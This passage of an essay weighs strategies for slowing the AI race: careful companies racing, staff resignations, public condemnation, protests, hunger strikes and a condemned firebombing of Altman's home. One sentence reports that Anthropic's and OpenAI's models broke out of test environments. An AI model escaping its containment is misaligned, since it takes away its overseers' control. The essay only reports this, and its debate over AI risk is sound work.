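Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining resembles Irving's plan in some respects, since the company chose its own terms and moved staff to safety work. But Anthropic tied any extension to its own progress on safety, and rivals cannot lengthen the delay by joining it. The delay therefore tests whether a leading company can survive a short pause, but it provides little evidence about whether one pause can cause another.

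### Building what others would build anyway

Alexander judges the choice by its consequences. Mowshowitz starts from the simpler rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He does not usually base ethics on fixed duties, but he thinks such work comes close to violating one. He accepts that decent people can disagree.

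Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C with an idea he learned from Alexander. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin connects this idea with the Golden Rule and Kant's ethics, under which people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

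Buterin argues that Plan C fails that test. Under the plan, the good side accelerates so that it can do what is needed before the bad side becomes dangerous, but every side considers itself good. Buterin compares it with a post by an American entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to dominate. Alexander sounds far more thoughtful and reluctant, but Buterin thinks the two plans are the same in practice. He says he has only medium confidence in his conclusions.

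In step one, a company following Plan C does the same things as an ordinary racer. The two differ only later, when Plan C calls for a joint pause and an ordinary racer would carry on. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart in advance unless the Plan C company binds itself now, for example by supporting laws that would force it to slow down or by letting inspectors in.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts Buterin's point that they might fail to agree on one. If bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender.

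He compares the situation with American politics, where he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not want one country to do it alone. He dislikes Twitter but stays there because he doesn't want to leave the public square to bad people.

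Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device, reasoning that a rival is building one and that its own people are more upstanding.

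These comparisons describe different situations. Pace's Mexican government can stop both groups, and Alexander also prefers to stop everyone when somebody has that power. Alexander's examples are about people who cannot stop the other side. Pace's doomsday company is closer to that problem, but it includes a risk that Alexander's examples lack. A careful AI company may endanger all of humanity by taking part, which a Democratic candidate or a Ukrainian soldier does not.

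People who agree about the risks of AI can still disagree about whether a careful company should build it, for moral reasons that no experiment can settle. Suppose the chance of extinction is 40 per cent if a careless company wins and 20 per cent if a careful one does. Someone who judges only by consequences would want the careful company to win, but someone who believes that nobody may expose billions of people to a 20 per cent risk without their consent would want it to stop, whatever its rivals do.

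Facts can narrow the disagreement over whether to work with AI's builders. If a careful company would leave the risk as high as a careless one, as MIRI expects, then even someone who judges only by consequences has no reason to help the careful one win. Nobody has yet measured how much safer a careful company is.

### What leaving changes

Mowshowitz considers it obvious that people get results when they quit a leading company and raise the alarm. Coxon's resignation got attention. Huamani notes that staff had left both companies over safety in earlier years, and none of those departures stopped the race.

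Coxon's effect on policy is harder to judge. Sanders had long called for AI regulation, and a bill as broad as his was probably in preparation before Coxon resigned. Amodei gave other reasons for his call to slow down, and Anthropic had admitted that summer that its own models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of test environments. The resignation may have affected the timing of what followed more than the content.

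Older cases give clearer evidence about what a departure can achieve. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing put most of his family's wealth at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. He helped to change a company rule, but OpenAI kept training larger models.

A threat from many employees at once is far more powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Safety campaigners could not easily copy this, because those employees had a job offer from Microsoft and wanted the company to carry on, but the episode shows how much a frontier company depends on its staff.

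In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including Palantir. Alexander expects a unilateral stop in AI to have the same result, with others continuing the work.

Joseph Rotblat's career suggests that leaving a project can make a difference many years later. He left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work continued without him. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

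Departures also change the company that remains. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses its best internal critics. If a company had 1,000 researchers, 100 of them deeply worried about extinction, and 50 of those quit, the worried share would fall from 10 per cent to about 5. Alexander's fear for Plan C is reasonable on this point. Hubinger's reply also carried weight partly because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic.

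But Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure slowed Anthropic a little and took nobody from its safety teams. SURA asks both kinds of employee to quit, but the case for quitting is much stronger for those whose work speeds up the race.

### Whether condemnation helps a coalition

People who openly condemn the builders hope to make the work shameful, so that fewer people do it. One reader of Tegmark's post pointed out that Asilomar needed no law, and that consensus and moral pressure also keep the press from naming victims of sexual assault. But following those norms takes little sacrifice, while a frontier researcher would have to give up a very large salary.

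Condemning the people who build AI may make them stop listening. The companies' employees are potential allies. In 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed the letter on tools for pacing, and several endorsed Sanders's bill. Many of them would probably not have signed a text that called their own work evil. But the bill they endorsed would outlaw much of what their employers do, so strong opposition to the work need not drive insiders away if it doesn't attack their character.

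Buterin thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from building large coalitions to building small ones, and he has some sympathy for the Chinese and other laboratories that publish their models. An appeal to keep the good companies ahead is unlikely to win over people at the companies labelled bad. This matters for a global halt because it needs China's consent.

Grace thinks her colleagues are too afraid of the public. She writes that some of them treat it like a wild god whose awakening could have almost any result, and she considers public involvement much less dangerous than that. Coxon's posts were a small test of this view, and within a month they had brought sympathetic politicians and a bill, but also accusations of fearmongering. American opinion did not split neatly along party lines, as the mix of signatories to the 2025 statement had already shown.

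In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads and damaging property, made observers less supportive of the movement, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that one group's radical tactics could increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. People who openly oppose AI companies might therefore help those who negotiate with them, as long as the public can tell the two groups apart. That may be difficult in AI safety, where the same few thousand people read the same forums and often know one another. Neither study was about AI, and both measured opinions, not whether laws changed.

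### Protests, hunger strikes and violence

Most protest against AI development has been small and peaceful, with marches, leaflets and rallies outside company offices. The activist group Stop AI has gone further by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests.

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop its race towards dangerous AI. His strike lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's offices in London and stopped after about a week because of his health. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did the same.

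Trazzi was therefore using a confrontational method to ask for a conditional pause, which even Alexander supports. Neither company stopped. In January 2026, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he would favour a pause if every company and country took part. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Hassabis had long wanted international coordination, so his answer is weak evidence that the hunger strike worked.

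In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, and some commentators blamed warnings about extinction for the attack. PauseAI and other campaign groups condemned it and repeated that they accept only peaceful methods.

Critics sometimes call the movement inconsistent for opposing private attacks, because Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states would enforce an international agreement, much as they might enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. A person can support that and still oppose private attacks, just as most people accept that police may use force and vigilantes may not. But Yudkowsky's proposal accepts a risk of war, and campaigners who leave that out give opponents an easy reply.

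Violence would also be a poor way to stop AI. A company can replace an executive and rebuild an office, and copies of its models would survive. Attacks would give companies a reason to hide their work, and a halt depends on inspectors being able to see it. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns to change governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to peaceful campaigns attracting more people, including people who work for the other side.
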